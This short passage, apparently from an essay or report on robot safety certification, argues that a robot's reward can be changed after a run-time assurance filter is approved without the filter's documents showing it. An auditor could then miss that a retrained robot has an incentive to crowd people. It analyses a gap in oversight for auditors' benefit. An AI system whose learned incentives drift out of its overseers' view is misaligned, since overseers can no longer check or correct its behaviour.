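The reward can also change while the filter stays the same. ASTM lists as one advantage of run-time assurance that developers can upgrade the complex controller after certification with few changes to the approval. A developer could then retrain the second robot with the first robot's reward, and the filter's specification, code and test reports would all remain accurate. Only the reward's change history would show the auditor that the robot now had an incentive to crowd people. The auditor would still have to watch the robot in the aisles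 to find out what it learned, because the history only shows what the developer trained it to do.
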